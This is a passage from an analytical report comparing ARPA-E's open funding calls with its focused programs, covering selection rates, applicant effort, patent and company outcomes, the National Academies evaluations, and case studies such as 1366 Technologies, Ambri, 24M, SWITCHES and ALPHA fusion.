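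The selection rate doesn't measure how many good proposals the funder had to turn down. Suppose an open call receives 100 proposals, a focused call receives 18, and each funds two. Their rates are 2 percent and 11 percent, much like ARPA-E's. The open call's rate is the same whether its 100 proposals include five excellent ones or only one. If there are five, the funder has to reject at least three of them and would do well to spend more on open calls. If there is only one, the funder has to fill the second place with something weaker.

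Comparing the two routes is harder still because a focused program's requirements discourage many people from applying, and they never appear in its applicant count. An inventor with a new wind turbine would not have applied to MOSAIC, the solar program, and neither would a solar team that couldn't meet its cost limit. Both could have applied to an OPEN round, where ARPA-E would have counted them among the rejected. If the agency counted every energy researcher whose work fell outside MOSAIC's topic as a rejected applicant, MOSAIC would look far more selective than any OPEN round.

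OPEN rounds are also three years apart, so each one may collect ideas that have been waiting for some time. ARPA-E's concept paper is now shorter than it used to be, which presumably attracts more applications, including more speculative ones. Making a call easier to enter can therefore make it look more selective, because a smaller share of applicants is chosen.

The rates are also calculated per proposal rather than per applicant. A large laboratory can submit a dozen concept papers, and may do so because each has a poor chance of selection.

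ARPA-E's record confirms that an open call gives the funder far more proposals per award than a focused program does. It doesn't show whether the two pools were equally good, and in the last section's calculation, even a small difference in quality reversed the result.

### Who the applicants are

No public source seems to break down ARPA-E's applicants by type of organization or previous experience, for either route. The best substitute is an old analysis of the winners, Nordan's *Who Wins ARPA-E Grants?* (2012), which found 183 awards worth $516 million in the agency's announcements. Universities led 44 percent of the projects, small companies led 30 percent, and larger companies, national laboratories and others led the rest. Nordan was a venture capitalist at Venrock, two of whose companies had links to ARPA-E awards.

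The topic of a focused program strongly affected who won. Start-ups and big companies dominated GRIDS, the program on storing electricity for the grid, because many of them already worked on the problem. In Electrofuels, a program on getting microbes to turn electricity into fuel, universities and national laboratories won more than 90% of the awards. Team structure also varied, with projects in a power electronics program averaging 2.7 subcontractors while every winner in a program on energy crops worked alone. An agency that wants more start-ups among its grantees may therefore get further by changing its topics than by changing its rules.

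Nordan goes beyond the evidence in arguing that start-ups with venture capital got no special treatment. They led 14 percent of the projects and received 19 percent of the money, while small companies without venture capital led 15 percent of the projects. These figures don't show how likely each group was to be selected, because that also depends on how many proposals each group submitted. If start-ups with venture capital submitted 5 percent of the proposals, they were selected at nearly three times the average rate, but if they submitted 30 percent, they were selected at about half the average rate.

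The comparison by state is a bit better because it adjusts for each state's share of new science and engineering PhDs. Massachusetts won about twice as many awards as its share would predict, California won about one and a half times as many, and Texas won about a third fewer. But PhD counts don't show how many researchers applied, so those in Massachusetts may have had a higher success rate or just applied more often.

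This analysis directly compares the routes only on award size. The average OPEN award was $3.7 million, against $2.8 million across all awards and $1.8 million in an air-conditioning program. The OPEN figure includes six awards that ARPA-E made outside any call. In 2009 the agency wanted OPEN projects that already had strong research and development plans, which may have favored more advanced teams with more expensive work. The difference later shrank. OPEN awards averaged about $2.4 million from 2012 to 2018, and the focused projects that Goldstein and Kearney followed to completion by 2015 ended up averaging the same amount.

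OPEN winners are spread across many technical fields. ARPA-E sorted the 37 winners of 2009 into ten areas after selecting them, from biomass and carbon capture to waste heat and water, so a typical area had three or four projects. BEEST alone selected nine teams working on car batteries. In the 2024 round, the projects at Oak Ridge National Laboratory apparently included work on the blanket that surrounds a fusion reactor, low-loss steel for transformers, and a cheaper way to make graphite.

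The two pools of applicants overlap. Oak Ridge also won money from NEWTON, a focused program on nuclear waste, at around the same time. Fusion Energy Base lists OPEN awards for fusion technology at Oak Ridge and Lawrence Livermore in January 2025, less than four months after awards in CHADWICK, a focused program on materials for the inner walls of fusion reactors. National laboratories know the agency well and are hardly newcomers. These are only a few cases, and a well-known laboratory can still have a new idea, but the overlap is a reason to doubt that an open call automatically reaches new people.

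Little is known about how first-time applicants fare. Every applicant was new to ARPA-E in 2009, and there seems to be no count of newcomers in later rounds. The focused programs offer some indirect evidence. Goldstein and Kearney found that selection in these programs was related to reviewers' scores for technical merit and impact, but had little or no relationship to their scores for a team's qualifications. This is surprising, because qualifications usually made up 30 percent of the overall score. Perhaps program directors cared more about ideas than track records, which would help newcomers. Or perhaps ARPA-E had already turned away the least experienced teams at the concept paper stage, so the remaining teams were all qualified enough.

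### How program directors choose

Goldstein and Kearney mainly asked how far ARPA-E departs from its reviewers' scores. They visited the agency twice, compiled the scores for full applications up to the end of 2015, and removed identifying information about applicants. They compared the agency's choices with those it would have made by ranking proposals on their average, lowest or highest score. They also interviewed nine current and former members of the technical staff.

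They excluded OPEN rounds because several program directors shared those decisions and ARPA-E didn't compare the proposals directly. Their data therefore can't show whether reviewers disagree more about OPEN proposals than about focused ones. Reviewers probably do, since for OPEN proposals they must also judge whether the problem matters, but there is no published evidence either way.

The study shows that focused programs are less cautious than one might expect. An extra point on the five-point scale raised a proposal's chance of selection by 19 percentage points, less than half the 47 that a strict ranking would have produced. A high top score helped a proposal, and a low bottom score did little harm once the top score was taken into account. Among proposals with the same average, directors tended to choose those that divided the reviewers. This last result is less secure because it lost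 statistical significance when Goldstein and Kearney dropped proposals with fewer than three reviews.

Directors also favored proposals that reviewers called "creative", even over others with the same average score. This correlation could be due to chance, since only 2 percent of reviews used the word and it was one of 15 the study tested.

In ARPA-E's focused programs, the director chooses the problem but is quite willing to back a controversial solution. A common argument for open calls, that focused programs fund only safe, conventional work, therefore seems wrong or at least exaggerated at ARPA-E. Open calls still have the advantage of letting in unexpected problems, but both kinds of program can fund unexpected approaches.

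Directors may also have set scores aside to get the mix of approaches they had described to auditors in 2012. BEEST, for example, funded new anode materials, new manufacturing processes and batteries without lithium. This makes selection rates even harder to interpret, since directors of focused programs may have rejected a proposal because they had already chosen a similar one.

Among 165 completed focused projects, those with low review scores did about as well on early measures of progress as those with high scores. This suggests that directors' discretion did no obvious harm. The result doesn't show that the reviewers' scores were worthless, because directors presumably chose low-scoring proposals only when they saw something special in them, and nobody knows how the high-scoring proposals they rejected would have turned out. Kearney also invests for a firm that backs some ARPA-E companies.

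The National Academies found that the share of winners that a strict ranking by score would have excluded ranged from about 30 percent in some focused programs to 91 percent in others. Some of that variation may come from differences in the proposals, but directors' preferences also differed. Some told Goldstein and Kearney that they wanted a mix of safe and risky projects, while others preferred all their projects to be risky.

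The people making these decisions have changed since then. Of the 32 program directors the National Academies studied in 2017, about a third had worked only in industry. *ARPA-E Plays Unique and Valuable Role in Energy Innovation* (Lowry, 2026) summarizes the Academies' new evaluation, which found that hiring has shifted toward people late in their careers and people from national laboratories. A large majority of today's directors have never worked at a start-up. They may not take the same risks as the directors of 2009 to 2015, and the Academies recommend that ARPA-E create performance measures that reward risk-taking.

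### The applicants' effort in a 1 percent call

OPEN 2009 funded 1 percent of its concept papers. No one measured the hours applicants spent, but a rough estimate can assume that a concept paper took 30 hours and a full application another 150, including the reply to reviewers. The 150 hours is somewhat more than the 116 that astronomers reported for a single application, because ARPA-E also asks for detailed budgets, milestones and an explanation of why other funders won't pay.

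If each concept paper took 30 hours and each full application took 150, the 3,700 papers took 111,000 hours and the 334 applications took about 50,000. The total is 161,000 hours, or about 80 years of full-time work, for 37 awards. At $100 an hour, that work would have cost $16 million, about a tenth of the money ARPA-E gave out. Halving or doubling both assumptions about hours gives a range of $8 million to $32 million.

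The same assumptions allow a comparison with the other calls:

| | OPEN 2009 | OPEN 2012 and 2015 | Focused programs to 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept papers per award | 100 | 50 | 9 |
| Full applications per award | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| Applicants' hours per award | about 4,350 | about 2,400 | about 760 |

Applicants thus did three to six times as much work per OPEN award as per focused award. This estimate leaves out the possibly considerable time that researchers spent at workshops and answering requests for information before a focused call. It also counts all time spent writing proposals as lost. If 38 percent of the writing was useful for the applicants' own research, as scientists in one of Myers's sources estimated for proposals in general, the net time lost to OPEN 2009 falls to about 100,000 hours.

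The two-stage process probably saved applicants a lot of time. If all 3,700 had written full applications at 150 hours each, they would have spent 555,000 hours. Many would not have applied, so the real saving was smaller.

About 70 percent of the estimated work in OPEN 2009 went into concept papers, even though each one was short. Efforts to reduce the work for applicants in an open call should therefore start with the first stage. Cutting the concept paper from 30 hours to 10 would save 74,000 hours, more than abolishing the full application. The saving would be smaller if the shorter form attracted more applicants, as it probably would at a call with these odds.

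Reviewing the concept papers took much less time than writing them. If three people each spent an hour on every paper, the 500 reviewers put in about 11,000 hours in total, or 22 hours each, which is a tenth of the time applicants spent writing. A funder that looks only at its own workload will therefore badly underestimate the total work an open call requires.

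## Patents, papers and companies from each route

Most statistics on ARPA-E's results combine OPEN and focused projects. The main exceptions are a few figures in the National Academies' 2017 assessment. More than a third of the projects in the first OPEN round had produced a patent by then, a higher share than in most focused programs but lower than in the best one. These differences may depend more on when the projects started and who ran them than on the kind of call.

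### ARPA-E against the rest of the department

Anna Goldstein, one of the two consultants who studied ARPA-E's records for the Academies, first compared its awards with those of two other Department of Energy offices. The Office of Science funds basic research, and the Office of Energy Efficiency and Renewable Energy (EERE) funds more applied work. Goldstein recorded each award's size, length, type of recipient and year, and linked it to the papers and patents that credited it. She left out projects led by national laboratories.

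| | ARPA-E | Office of Science | EERE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awards with at least one paper | 44% | 27% | 18% |
| Awards with at least one patent | 13% | 2% | 5% |
| Award money per patent | $8.2 million | $18.1 million | $28.4 million |

ARPA-E led the Office of Science in papers because its awards were larger and slightly longer. Once Goldstein controlled for these differences, the two published at the same rate, while ARPA-E stayed well ahead of EERE. ARPA-E's lead in patents looks more solid. Its recipients had three times the odds of getting a patent that EERE recipients had, and its patents contained more claims, the numbered statements that define what an inventor owns.

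Only 13 percent of ARPA-E's awards produced any patents. The agency had one patent per $8.2 million and its average award was $2.7 million, which works out to about one patent for every three awards. The awards that produced any must therefore have averaged about two and a half patents each.

Goldstein and Narayanamurti (2018), in *Simultaneous Pursuit of Discovery and Invention in the US Department of Energy*, found that ARPA-E awards were also significantly more likely than similar awards to lead to both a paper and a patent. In an earlier version, which covered nearly 4,000 awards from 2010 to 2015, they estimated that the odds were at least five times higher. The think tank ITIF (2018) reported averages of 0.52 patents and 2.42 papers per ARPA-E project. These results are good evidence that ARPA-E is productive, but they don't help a funder choose between open calls and focused programs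 because they combine awards from both.

### OPEN 2009 against the focused programs

Goldstein then looked at differences among ARPA-E's own projects. She added three signs of commercial progress, which the agency calls market engagement: private follow-on funding, public follow-on funding and the founding of a company. The National Academies reported these results by program:

| Call | Result |
|---|---|
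| OPEN 2009 | More than a third of projects had a patent |
| BEEST (car batteries) | 60% had a patent; among the two best programs for new companies and follow-on funding |
| GRIDS (grid storage) | Every project had a patent, a paper or market engagement; the other of the two best for companies and funding |
| IMPACCT (carbon capture) | Over 80% had published; every project had a patent, a paper or market engagement |
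| Electrofuels (fuel from microbes) | Over 80% had published |
| Most programs | No patents yet |

The Academies called the OPEN figure "particularly striking" because the round covered so many technologies. BEEST's figure of 60 percent is higher, but Goldstein and Kearney report that BEEST funded only ten teams, so it represents six projects. OPEN 2009 had 37 projects, of which at least 13 must have had a patent. If the two calls were equally good at producing patents, BEEST would still come out this far ahead by chance about one time in seven.

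BEEST is also in the table because it did well, and the best of many programs will look impressive even if all of them are equally good. The perfect records of GRIDS and IMPACCT raise the same problem. Among the completed focused projects that Goldstein and Kearney studied, 75 percent had a paper, a patent application or some market engagement. At that rate, a program of 12 projects would have a perfect record about 3 percent of the time. ARPA-E had more than 30 focused programs, so one perfect record would be unremarkable, and two are only weak evidence that those programs were better than the others. Luck may also partly explain why OPEN 2009 is in the table.

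BEEST does even better on cost. Its $35 million budget works out to about $6 million for each project with a patent, compared with about $12 million for OPEN 2009, which awarded $158 million. A twofold difference would matter to a funder if it were consistent across programs, but nobody has shown that it is.

The percentages in the table are not adjusted for differences between projects. An adjusted comparison was possible because Goldstein had each project's program, funding, length, type of organization and team. The National Academies had also asked ARPA-E for complete descriptions of its open and focused projects, including whether each was a small exploratory effort or a full one. The Academies' chapter gives only the raw shares by program. The National Academies' *Consultants’ Reports of Data Analysis* lists two working papers, one of which contains Goldstein's full analysis.

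### Older projects have more patents

Timing alone could explain why OPEN 2009 beat most focused programs. ARPA-E patents took an average of four years to arrive, and most of the agency's projects were less than four years old at the time of the assessment. ARPA-E selected the OPEN 2009 projects in October 2009, so they were about six years old by the end of 2015.

Suppose that 40 percent of the projects in every program eventually get a patent, and that the wait follows a bell curve with an average of four years and a standard deviation of one and a half. The share of projects with a patent would then grow like this:

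| Years since the project started | Projects with a patent |
|---|---|
| 2 | 4% |
| 3 | 10% |
| 4 | 20% |
| 5 | 30% |
| 6 | 36% |

A program of 12 projects just as good as OPEN 2009 would have a 64 percent chance of having no patents after two years. The real chance is probably higher, because Goldstein could only measure the wait for patents that had already arrived. The slower ones were not yet in the data, so the true average wait must be longer than four years.

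Timing can't explain BEEST's lead, however. ARPA-E published the BEEST call in 2010, so the OPEN 2009 projects had a few months' head start. Correcting for age would help most other focused programs much more than BEEST, which would gain only a little.

Goldstein and Kearney partly avoided the delay by counting patent applications and looking only at completed projects. Of the 165 focused projects they studied, 42 percent had applied for a patent, 45 percent had published, 32 percent had some market engagement, and only 8 percent had all three. They defined market engagement more broadly than the Academies did, including acquisitions, stock market listings and products on sale, and relied on recipients' own reports.

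This allows a rough comparison with OPEN 2009. Every patent starts as an application, so more than a third of the OPEN 2009 projects must have applied for one, and probably many more had applications pending. That would put OPEN 2009 about level with the completed focused projects, or somewhat above them, though many of those focused projects were younger and had less money. Nothing in the early patent record suggests that open calls did worse.

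### Universities publish and start-ups raise money

The type of organization leading a project has a large effect on what the project produces. In Goldstein and Kearney's data on focused projects, differences between programs explained about 16 percent of the variation in whether a project led to a publication. Adding the type of organization raised that to 36 percent, while adding the size of the award raised it by less than one percentage point.

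Universities and national laboratories led most of the Electrofuels projects, so that program's publication record may largely reflect who took part. Any call that attracts academics will probably look good when judged by publications, whatever the quality of the science.

The mix of organizations can even reverse a comparison. In this invented example, focused projects are 10 percentage points more likely to publish, whoever leads them:

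| | Universities that publish | Companies that publish | Projects led by universities | All projects that publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPEN round | 70% | 20% | 70% | 55% |
| Focused programs | 80% | 30% | 40% | 50% |

The OPEN round still comes out ahead overall, because it has more universities. ARPA-E doesn't seem to publish the mix of organizations on each route, and without it no one can tell whether the real figures are distorted in the same way.

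The commercial measures also depend on the type of organization funded. According to the National Academies, all 20 companies founded after an ARPA-E award came from university projects, while existing start-ups held 64 percent of the awards that attracted private follow-on funding. A call that mostly selects start-ups will therefore seem good at attracting investors and poor at creating companies.

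Established firms did worse than other recipients on nearly everything Goldstein measured, but that doesn't mean their projects failed. Engineers at a large firm have little reason to publish. The firm can keep an invention secret instead of patenting it, and it can pay for the next stage itself, which doesn't count as follow-on funding.

Some programs also had aims that these measures don't cover. ARPA-E set up GRID DATA to produce free models and datasets of the electricity system, so it could succeed completely without producing any patents or companies. Counting it as a program without patents makes focused programs look less successful than they are.

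Teams that combined several organizations were more likely to publish, patent or attract follow-on funding. The Academies couldn't tell whether working together helps or whether strong projects find partners more easily. Either way, the routes may differ in how many such teams they fund.

### The first round was unusual

OPEN 2009 does not represent the later OPEN rounds well. ARPA-E had no focused programs when it published that call, so an inventor with a new car battery had to apply to OPEN, but a year later could have applied to BEEST, a focused program. The first round therefore drew on every field, including those that soon got their own programs. Later rounds depended more on unusual topics and on ideas that had missed a focused call.

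Its projects also received larger awards than later ones, and they already had strong development plans because ARPA-E had asked for them. A team close to a working invention can usually patent sooner.

A better comparison would match projects from the same year and field, with similar leaders and budgets. It would also need about 375 projects from each route to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference of ten percentage points, such as 35 percent against 45. OPEN 2009 and BEEST had 47 projects between them. All six OPEN rounds have 342, and there are many more focused projects, so a rough version is now feasible, although matching closely by field would quickly shrink the sample.

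### The start-ups that ARPA-E funded in 2010

Goldstein, Claudia Doblinger, Erin Baker and Laura Diaz Anadon later compared start-ups that ARPA-E had funded in 2010 with similar clean-technology companies, including some that EERE had funded, in a 2020 *Nature Energy* paper. According to UMass Amherst, where Baker works, the study included 25 ARPA-E start-ups. Goldstein told Federal News Network that the wider set covered any company that marketed itself as a solution to an environmental problem, so it included agriculture and water as well as energy.

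After their awards, ARPA-E's start-ups patented at twice the rate of the others, even when the researchers accounted for other influences on patenting. Goldstein told Physics Today that she considered this the important finding. But ARPA-E's start-ups were not significantly more or less likely to succeed commercially than those with EERE money or other clean-technology start-ups. The researchers concluded that ARPA-E had not fully solved the "valley of death", the stage at which a technology works but can't attract enough money for a full-scale demonstration.

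With only 25 companies, the study could easily have missed a moderate commercial advantage. The doubling in patents is more convincing because it was large enough to detect even in a small sample.

The published comparison can't be used to compare the two routes. Its 25 start-ups may well include winners of both OPEN 2009 and the first focused programs, since ARPA-E usually takes about three months to negotiate an award after selection. Dividing the start-ups by route would not help much because the groups would be so small. If ten came from OPEN and 15 from focused programs, success rates of 20 percent in one group and 67 percent in the other would be only just statistically significant.

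### The 2026 evaluation

The National Academies (2026) published a second evaluation in August 2026, when far more results were available. The Department of Energy paid for it, and the Academies disclosed that two committee members had conflicts of interest. One advised an investment firm that had backed ARPA-E-funded technologies, and the other managed laboratory staff who were receiving ARPA-E funding.

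According to Hiar, the evaluation found that ARPA-E's 1,700 or more projects had led to at least 173 companies, which raised $15.2 billion from private equity investors. That is about one company for every ten projects and an average of $88 million per company, though a few companies probably raised much of the money. The environmental news outlet Grist reported over 1,400 patents and more than $20 billion in additional funding.

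The first assessment came early. By mid-2015, only 74 patents had acknowledged ARPA-E's support. If that count is comparable to the later one, about 95 percent of the agency's patents have come since then, and the published comparison of OPEN 2009 with focused programs uses little more than the first 5 percent.

The Academies also compared companies that won awards with companies that applied and were rejected. According to Lowry's summary, the winners had more patents and follow-on funding in the years after the award. Rejected applicants are a better comparison group than companies that never applied, because they also wanted ARPA-E's money and had a project to propose. But ARPA-E tries to choose the most promising applicants, so its winners should do better even if the money makes no difference.

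Researchers can often reduce this problem by comparing applicants just above and just below a cut-off score. That is difficult at ARPA-E because the agency has no firm cut-off. About half the winners in its focused programs would have lost if it had followed its reviewers' average scores.

The results the Academies announced don't separate OPEN awards from focused ones, and splitting the comparison of winners and losers by route would be misleading. If selection were equally accurate on both routes and the money had no effect, selection rates of 2 percent for OPEN and 11 percent for focused programs would still make the difference in quality between winners and losers almost 30 percent larger in the OPEN round. A funder could mistake that for proof that open calls help companies more.

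The 2026 results are compatible with those of 2020, though they seem more favorable. ARPA-E's start-ups may raise more money than those it turned down and still do no better commercially than start-ups with other backers. The 2026 evaluation also covers many more years of awards. The Academies still see a shortage of money for companies commercializing a technology, and recommend raising the annual budget for SCALEUP awards from roughly $40 million to $120 million.

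Grist also reports that around 40 percent of ARPA-E's grants led to "crowding in", in which other companies try to copy a technology once a start-up has shown that it works. A project's own patents and investment don't measure this important benefit. Separate figures for each route would be especially useful, since focused programs are partly meant to build up a whole field.

The agency's results may also change because it now hires more program directors who come from national laboratories or are late in their careers, and fewer who have worked only in industry. The Academies recommend recruiting people from a wider range of fields and career stages.

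This shift probably matters more for focused programs than for OPEN rounds, because each focused program depends heavily on one director. Former laboratory staff may know the science better but the market less well, and so might produce more papers and fewer companies. No one seems to have tested this, but it is a reason not to assume that today's focused programs will repeat the record of BEEST and GRIDS.

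### Do patents and investment measure public benefit?

Congress created ARPA-E to reduce energy imports and emissions, improve efficiency and keep the United States ahead in energy technology. A patent alone achieves none of these goals. Nelson (2021), who studied how people have described the agency's purposes and results, argues that the measures federal research programs report are often weak evidence of public benefit. A company can raise a lot of money and close before it sells anything useful, and investors can profit even if energy gets no cheaper or cleaner for everyone else.

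Goldstein accepts part of this criticism. She told Federal News Network that research aims to create new knowledge, not patents, and that her team used patents as a substitute because lower costs and new products take longer to appear. This is a reasonable argument for counting patents early on, but a weaker one for relying on them after 17 years, when some of the technologies have had time to reach the market.

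The National Academies gave a similar reply in 2017. They had wanted to measure social, economic and environmental effects but thought it was too soon. Arati Prabhakar, then director of DARPA, had told them that there were "no viable metrics for judging success" at an agency of this kind. To show how long success can take, the Academies cited the history of information storage. Magnetic tape and magnetic disks each took more than 40 years of development to store more information per dollar than printed paper. Punch cards also looked promising at first but never reached that point.

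That example also shows that we can learn little from an early comparison of the routes. If one or two projects eventually provide most of the benefit, the better route will be the one that funded them, and the share of projects with a patent after six years is almost no help in predicting which route that will be. In 2026 the Academies asked ARPA-E to measure its broader effects better and to publish what it learned from projects that missed their milestones. Reporting those results separately for OPEN and focused projects would cost little more.

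## Projects and programs followed from call to result

Case histories can sometimes show why a project succeeded or failed, and whether the kind of call had anything to do with it, which averages can't. But people mostly write them about projects that went well. ARPA-E (2017) is a booklet of selected successes, published when the agency had funded over 580 projects. Even if only 3 percent of them had gone very well, the agency would have had 17 to write about.

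A success story can show that a project can get from an open call to a working production line, for instance, but not how often projects do. Counting success stories doesn't help to compare open calls with focused programs either, because OPEN rounds account for only about a fifth of ARPA-E's projects. Even if every project had the same chance of success, there would be about one OPEN story for every four others.

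The National Academies chose more carefully for their 2017 assessment. They aimed for similar numbers from both kinds of call and included some projects that had disappointed. Of the ten projects they picked, their success group contained three of the six OPEN projects and two of the four focused ones. The 50 percent share for each kind of call reflects only which cases the committee picked, not how often such projects succeed.

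### Casting silicon wafers directly

Manufacturers of solar panels usually grow a large block of silicon and saw it into thin wafers, which turns about half the silicon to dust. 1366 Technologies, a start-up from MIT, wanted to form each wafer directly from molten silicon. According to ARPA-E's project sheet, *Cost-Effective Silicon Wafers for Solar Cells* (2012), the company won $4 million in the first OPEN round.

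The idea was already past its earliest stage. By December 2009, the company had made hundreds of wafers 50 millimeters wide, according to ARPA-E's *Categorical Exclusion Determination* (2009), a form that exempted the project from a full environmental review. *Kerfless Silicon Precursor Wafer Formed by Rapid Solidification* (2011), a report on earlier federally supported work, puts the efficiency of the first solar cells at 10 percent. 1366 told ARPA-E it would make standard 156-millimeter wafers good enough for cells with 20 percent efficiency.

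It reached the standard size. Efficiency rose to 15.9 percent on small test cells, according to *1366 Direct Wafer*, a report on the company's next federal project. Under the award, ARPA-E's program director also let the company try a way of making wafers that its venture investors had not backed, and this method became its production process.

The project produced no papers, and no patents because it built on inventions that 1366 had already patented. The company raised more than $50 million afterward, which a count of patents and papers would miss. pv magazine's *1366 receives USD$150 million DOE loan guarantee to develop "revolutionary" wafer process* (2011) reports that it also received a federal loan guarantee of $150 million in 2011. 1366 Technologies' *1366 Project Silicon* records sales contracts for 40 megawatts of wafers and a partnership with the solar manufacturer Hanwha Q Cells.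 In 2015 1366 announced a factory in New York State, and Hanwha agreed to buy 700 megawatts of wafers from it over five years. The National Academies concluded in 2017 that 1366 was "well on its way to becoming a successful company".

But 1366 never built the New York factory. In 2021 it merged with Hunt Perovskite Technologies to form CubicPV, which in 2024 dropped its own plan for a large US wafer factory after wafer prices collapsed. Solar power had become cheap without the new process, and Grist attributes the lower prices to China's massive investment in manufacturing.

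ARPA-E's original promise was also optimistic. In the project sheet, ARPA-E predicted that the technology could cut the cost of wafers by 80 percent and help halve the cost of solar electricity by 2020. Wafers made up about 40 percent of a panel's cost, so an 80 percent cut would have made panels about 32 percent cheaper. Halving the cost of solar electricity would have required other savings as well.

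This outcome is weak evidence against open calls, since a focused program on wafers would have faced the same Chinese competition. The OPEN round let ARPA-E support a solar company before it had any focused programs. The drawback was that 1366 was the agency's only project on new ways to produce silicon, so there was no other team to learn from or compare it with.

### The liquid-metal battery

ARPA-E's *Electroville* (2012) describes another winner from the first OPEN round. MIT professor Donald Sadoway based a battery for the electricity grid on the way smelters make aluminum. It has two electrodes of liquid metal with molten salt between them. The three liquids have different densities and don't mix, so they settle into layers, and the battery needs no solid separator. ARPA-E awarded the project $6.9 million over three years, well above the round's average.

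Sadoway's team set itself demanding targets. ARPA-E's *Categorical Exclusion Determination* (2010) lists a cost below $50 per kilowatt-hour among the requirements, along with thousands of deep discharges over many years. That cost was half the target ARPA-E later set for GRIDS, its focused program on grid storage. So an open call doesn't necessarily lead to easier targets, although Sadoway's applied only to his own project.

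The MIT group began with magnesium and antimony, then moved to lithium with a mixture of antimony and lead, which works at a lower temperature. In a 2014 paper in *Nature*, the group projected from more than 450 charging cycles that these cells would keep over 85 percent of their capacity after ten years of daily use. By then the project's partner, Liquid Metal Battery Corporation, had renamed itself Ambri and was trying to turn the idea into a product.

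That proved much harder. Ambri struggled to make seals that lasted at high temperatures, laid off staff in 2015 and later changed its chemistry again. In 2021 it raised $144 million, about 20 times the ARPA-E award, but it filed for bankruptcy in May 2024 and a group of its lenders bought the business.

The battery had a major paper, a company and a great deal of private investment, so it did well on the measures that had made 1366 look unproductive. Neither project has yet changed the energy system. An evaluator looking at Ambri in 2021 would have reached a very different conclusion from one looking in 2024.

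Both projects came from a well-connected university. The first round was open to unusual ideas, but its winners included an MIT laboratory and four start-ups with strong links to MIT, according to the MIT Energy Initiative's *MIT an engine of energy innovation*. These five of the 37 projects received $24.8 million, about 16 percent of the money.

### One battery idea, two calls

24M is probably the most useful case for comparing the routes, because its founder took the same idea to both. Yet-Ming Chiang, also at MIT, wanted to suspend the active materials of a lithium-ion battery in a slurry. ARPA-E rejected his application to OPEN 2009. One reviewer accepted that the idea was novel but wrote that it was "not clear if it would have a transformational impact on the industry".

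David Danielson, a program director, then suggested that Chiang apply to BEEST, the focused program on car batteries. This time ARPA-E awarded $6 million. Chiang no longer had to prove that the problem mattered, which may have helped.

But ARPA-E had also begun to let applicants answer their reviewers, which it hadn't done in OPEN 2009, and Chiang had talked to Danielson about how DARPA's program managers overrule peer review to fund radical ideas. His second proposal might have won in an open call that let applicants answer their reviewers.

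Within three months of receiving the money, 24M dropped the flowing battery it had proposed. It decided to use the slurry to make thick electrodes for a battery that doesn't flow, and it thought the best market was the grid rather than cars. Danielson accepted the change, and the company later received more money from GRIDS. A focused program can evidently be flexible about both the solution and the application.

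### SWITCHES as a whole program

SWITCHES (Strategies for Wide-Bandgap, Inexpensive Transistors for Controlling High-Efficiency Systems) was a focused program on power electronics, the devices that convert and control electricity in motors, electric cars and solar installations. Silicon transistors dominate the field but become inefficient above about 400 to 500 volts. Wide-bandgap semiconductors such as gallium nitride can handle higher voltages with smaller losses, but they were expensive and less familiar to manufacturers.

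ARPA-E's main target was a cost below 10 cents per ampere for a device that could handle 1,200 volts and 100 amperes, or $10 for the whole device. The National Academies describe four tasks:

1. Make a crack-free base, or substrate, by an affordable method.
2. Grow a semiconductor layer with the right electronic properties on it.
3. Build working devices that withstand higher and higher voltages.
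4. Plan how to bring the technology to market.

The first three tasks depend on each other. A good transistor design is of little use if nobody can make the crystal underneath it cheaply, and cheap crystals are of little use unless somebody builds devices on them. ARPA-E therefore divided its 14 projects about equally between substrates and transistors. Separate awards could have produced seven transistor designs and no affordable material to make them from. Eleven of the projects worked on gallium nitride, two on diamond and one on silicon carbide.

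The project list suggests that teams did connect the two halves. The transistor developer Avogy partnered with the crystal maker Soraa. Kyma, another crystal maker, worked with both and also partnered with the transistor developer HRL Laboratories. The teams probably formed these partnerships when they applied, so the call may have brought them together before ARPA-E began managing the projects. Some might have worked together without the call.

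The common cost target let the program director, Tim Heidel, compare otherwise dissimilar materials. His team was in contact with each project at least ten times a year, and ARPA-E canceled two of the 14 within two years. The only two projects listed as ending by 2015 were on growing gallium nitride crystals. If those were the canceled projects, ARPA-E could stop them without abandoning the task, because other teams were still working on it. When ARPA-E cancels a lone OPEN project, by contrast, it may give up on the problem altogether.

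But the cancellations aren't strong evidence that focused programs are stricter. ARPA-E had canceled 5 percent of all its projects by 2016, and at that rate a program of 14 projects would have at least two canceled about one time in six.

The main weakness of SWITCHES was that Infineon, Panasonic, Texas Instruments and most other large manufacturers didn't take part. The National Academies worried that nobody would be ready to take over a successful technology, which would need another two to five years of funding after a typical three-year project. Large manufacturers had little reason to join, because they had reliable suppliers of silicon and changing materials would be expensive. Program directors can't make leading companies want a technology, even when they set a target that ought to appeal to the market.

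A large manufacturer did enter the field a decade later. Avogy's technology passed to NexGen Power Systems, which closed in 2023. Onsemi then bought NexGen's factory in New York State, and in 2025 it announced its own vertical gallium nitride devices, the type Avogy had worked on. A program can thus help sustain a technology until a large company wants it, though in this case two start-ups failed before that happened.

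The SWITCHES call specified a market, but an OPEN project at Harvard had to find one much later. The team won $2.75 million in OPEN 2012 for a slippery coating modeled on the pitcher plant, which traps insects. It spent six months with ARPA-E looking for the best use and chose refrigerator coils, which shed frost faster when coated. A start-up followed in 2014. Close management could help an OPEN project find a market, but only after the agency had committed the money.

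### Fusion from ALPHA to BETHE

ARPA-E funded no fusion research in its first two OPEN rounds. *Retrospective of the ARPA-E ALPHA fusion program* (Nehl, Umstattd and colleagues, 2019) attributes this partly to the belief that fusion required enormous facilities and was unsuitable for a small agency. ARPA-E began funding fusion in 2014 through a focused program, ALPHA.

Nehl and colleagues, some of whom worked on ALPHA, give three reasons for starting the program: theoretical analyses that pointed to cheaper kinds of fusion, promising experiments at Sandia National Laboratories, and growing private investment. None of these came from an OPEN project. ALPHA supported nine teams working at plasma densities between those of the two mainstream approaches, where experiments might be much cheaper.

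One team, from the University of Washington and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, worked on the Z-pinch, in which an electric current runs through a column of fuel and creates a magnetic field that squeezes it. The column normally breaks up almost at once, but the team stabilized it by making the fuel flow at different speeds at its center and edge. Under ALPHA, the column stayed stable for 5 to 20 millionths of a second, several orders of magnitude longer than an ordinary one lasts.

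The Washington researchers founded Zap Energy in 2017. According to *Retrospective of the ARPA-E BETHE-GAMOW-Era Fusion Programs and Project Cohorts* (Hsu, Handley and colleagues, 2025), Zap then won $6.8 million in OPEN 2018 and another $1 million in BETHE, a focused program that ARPA-E announced in 2019. For Zap, the open call kept promising work going between two focused programs rather than discovering the company.

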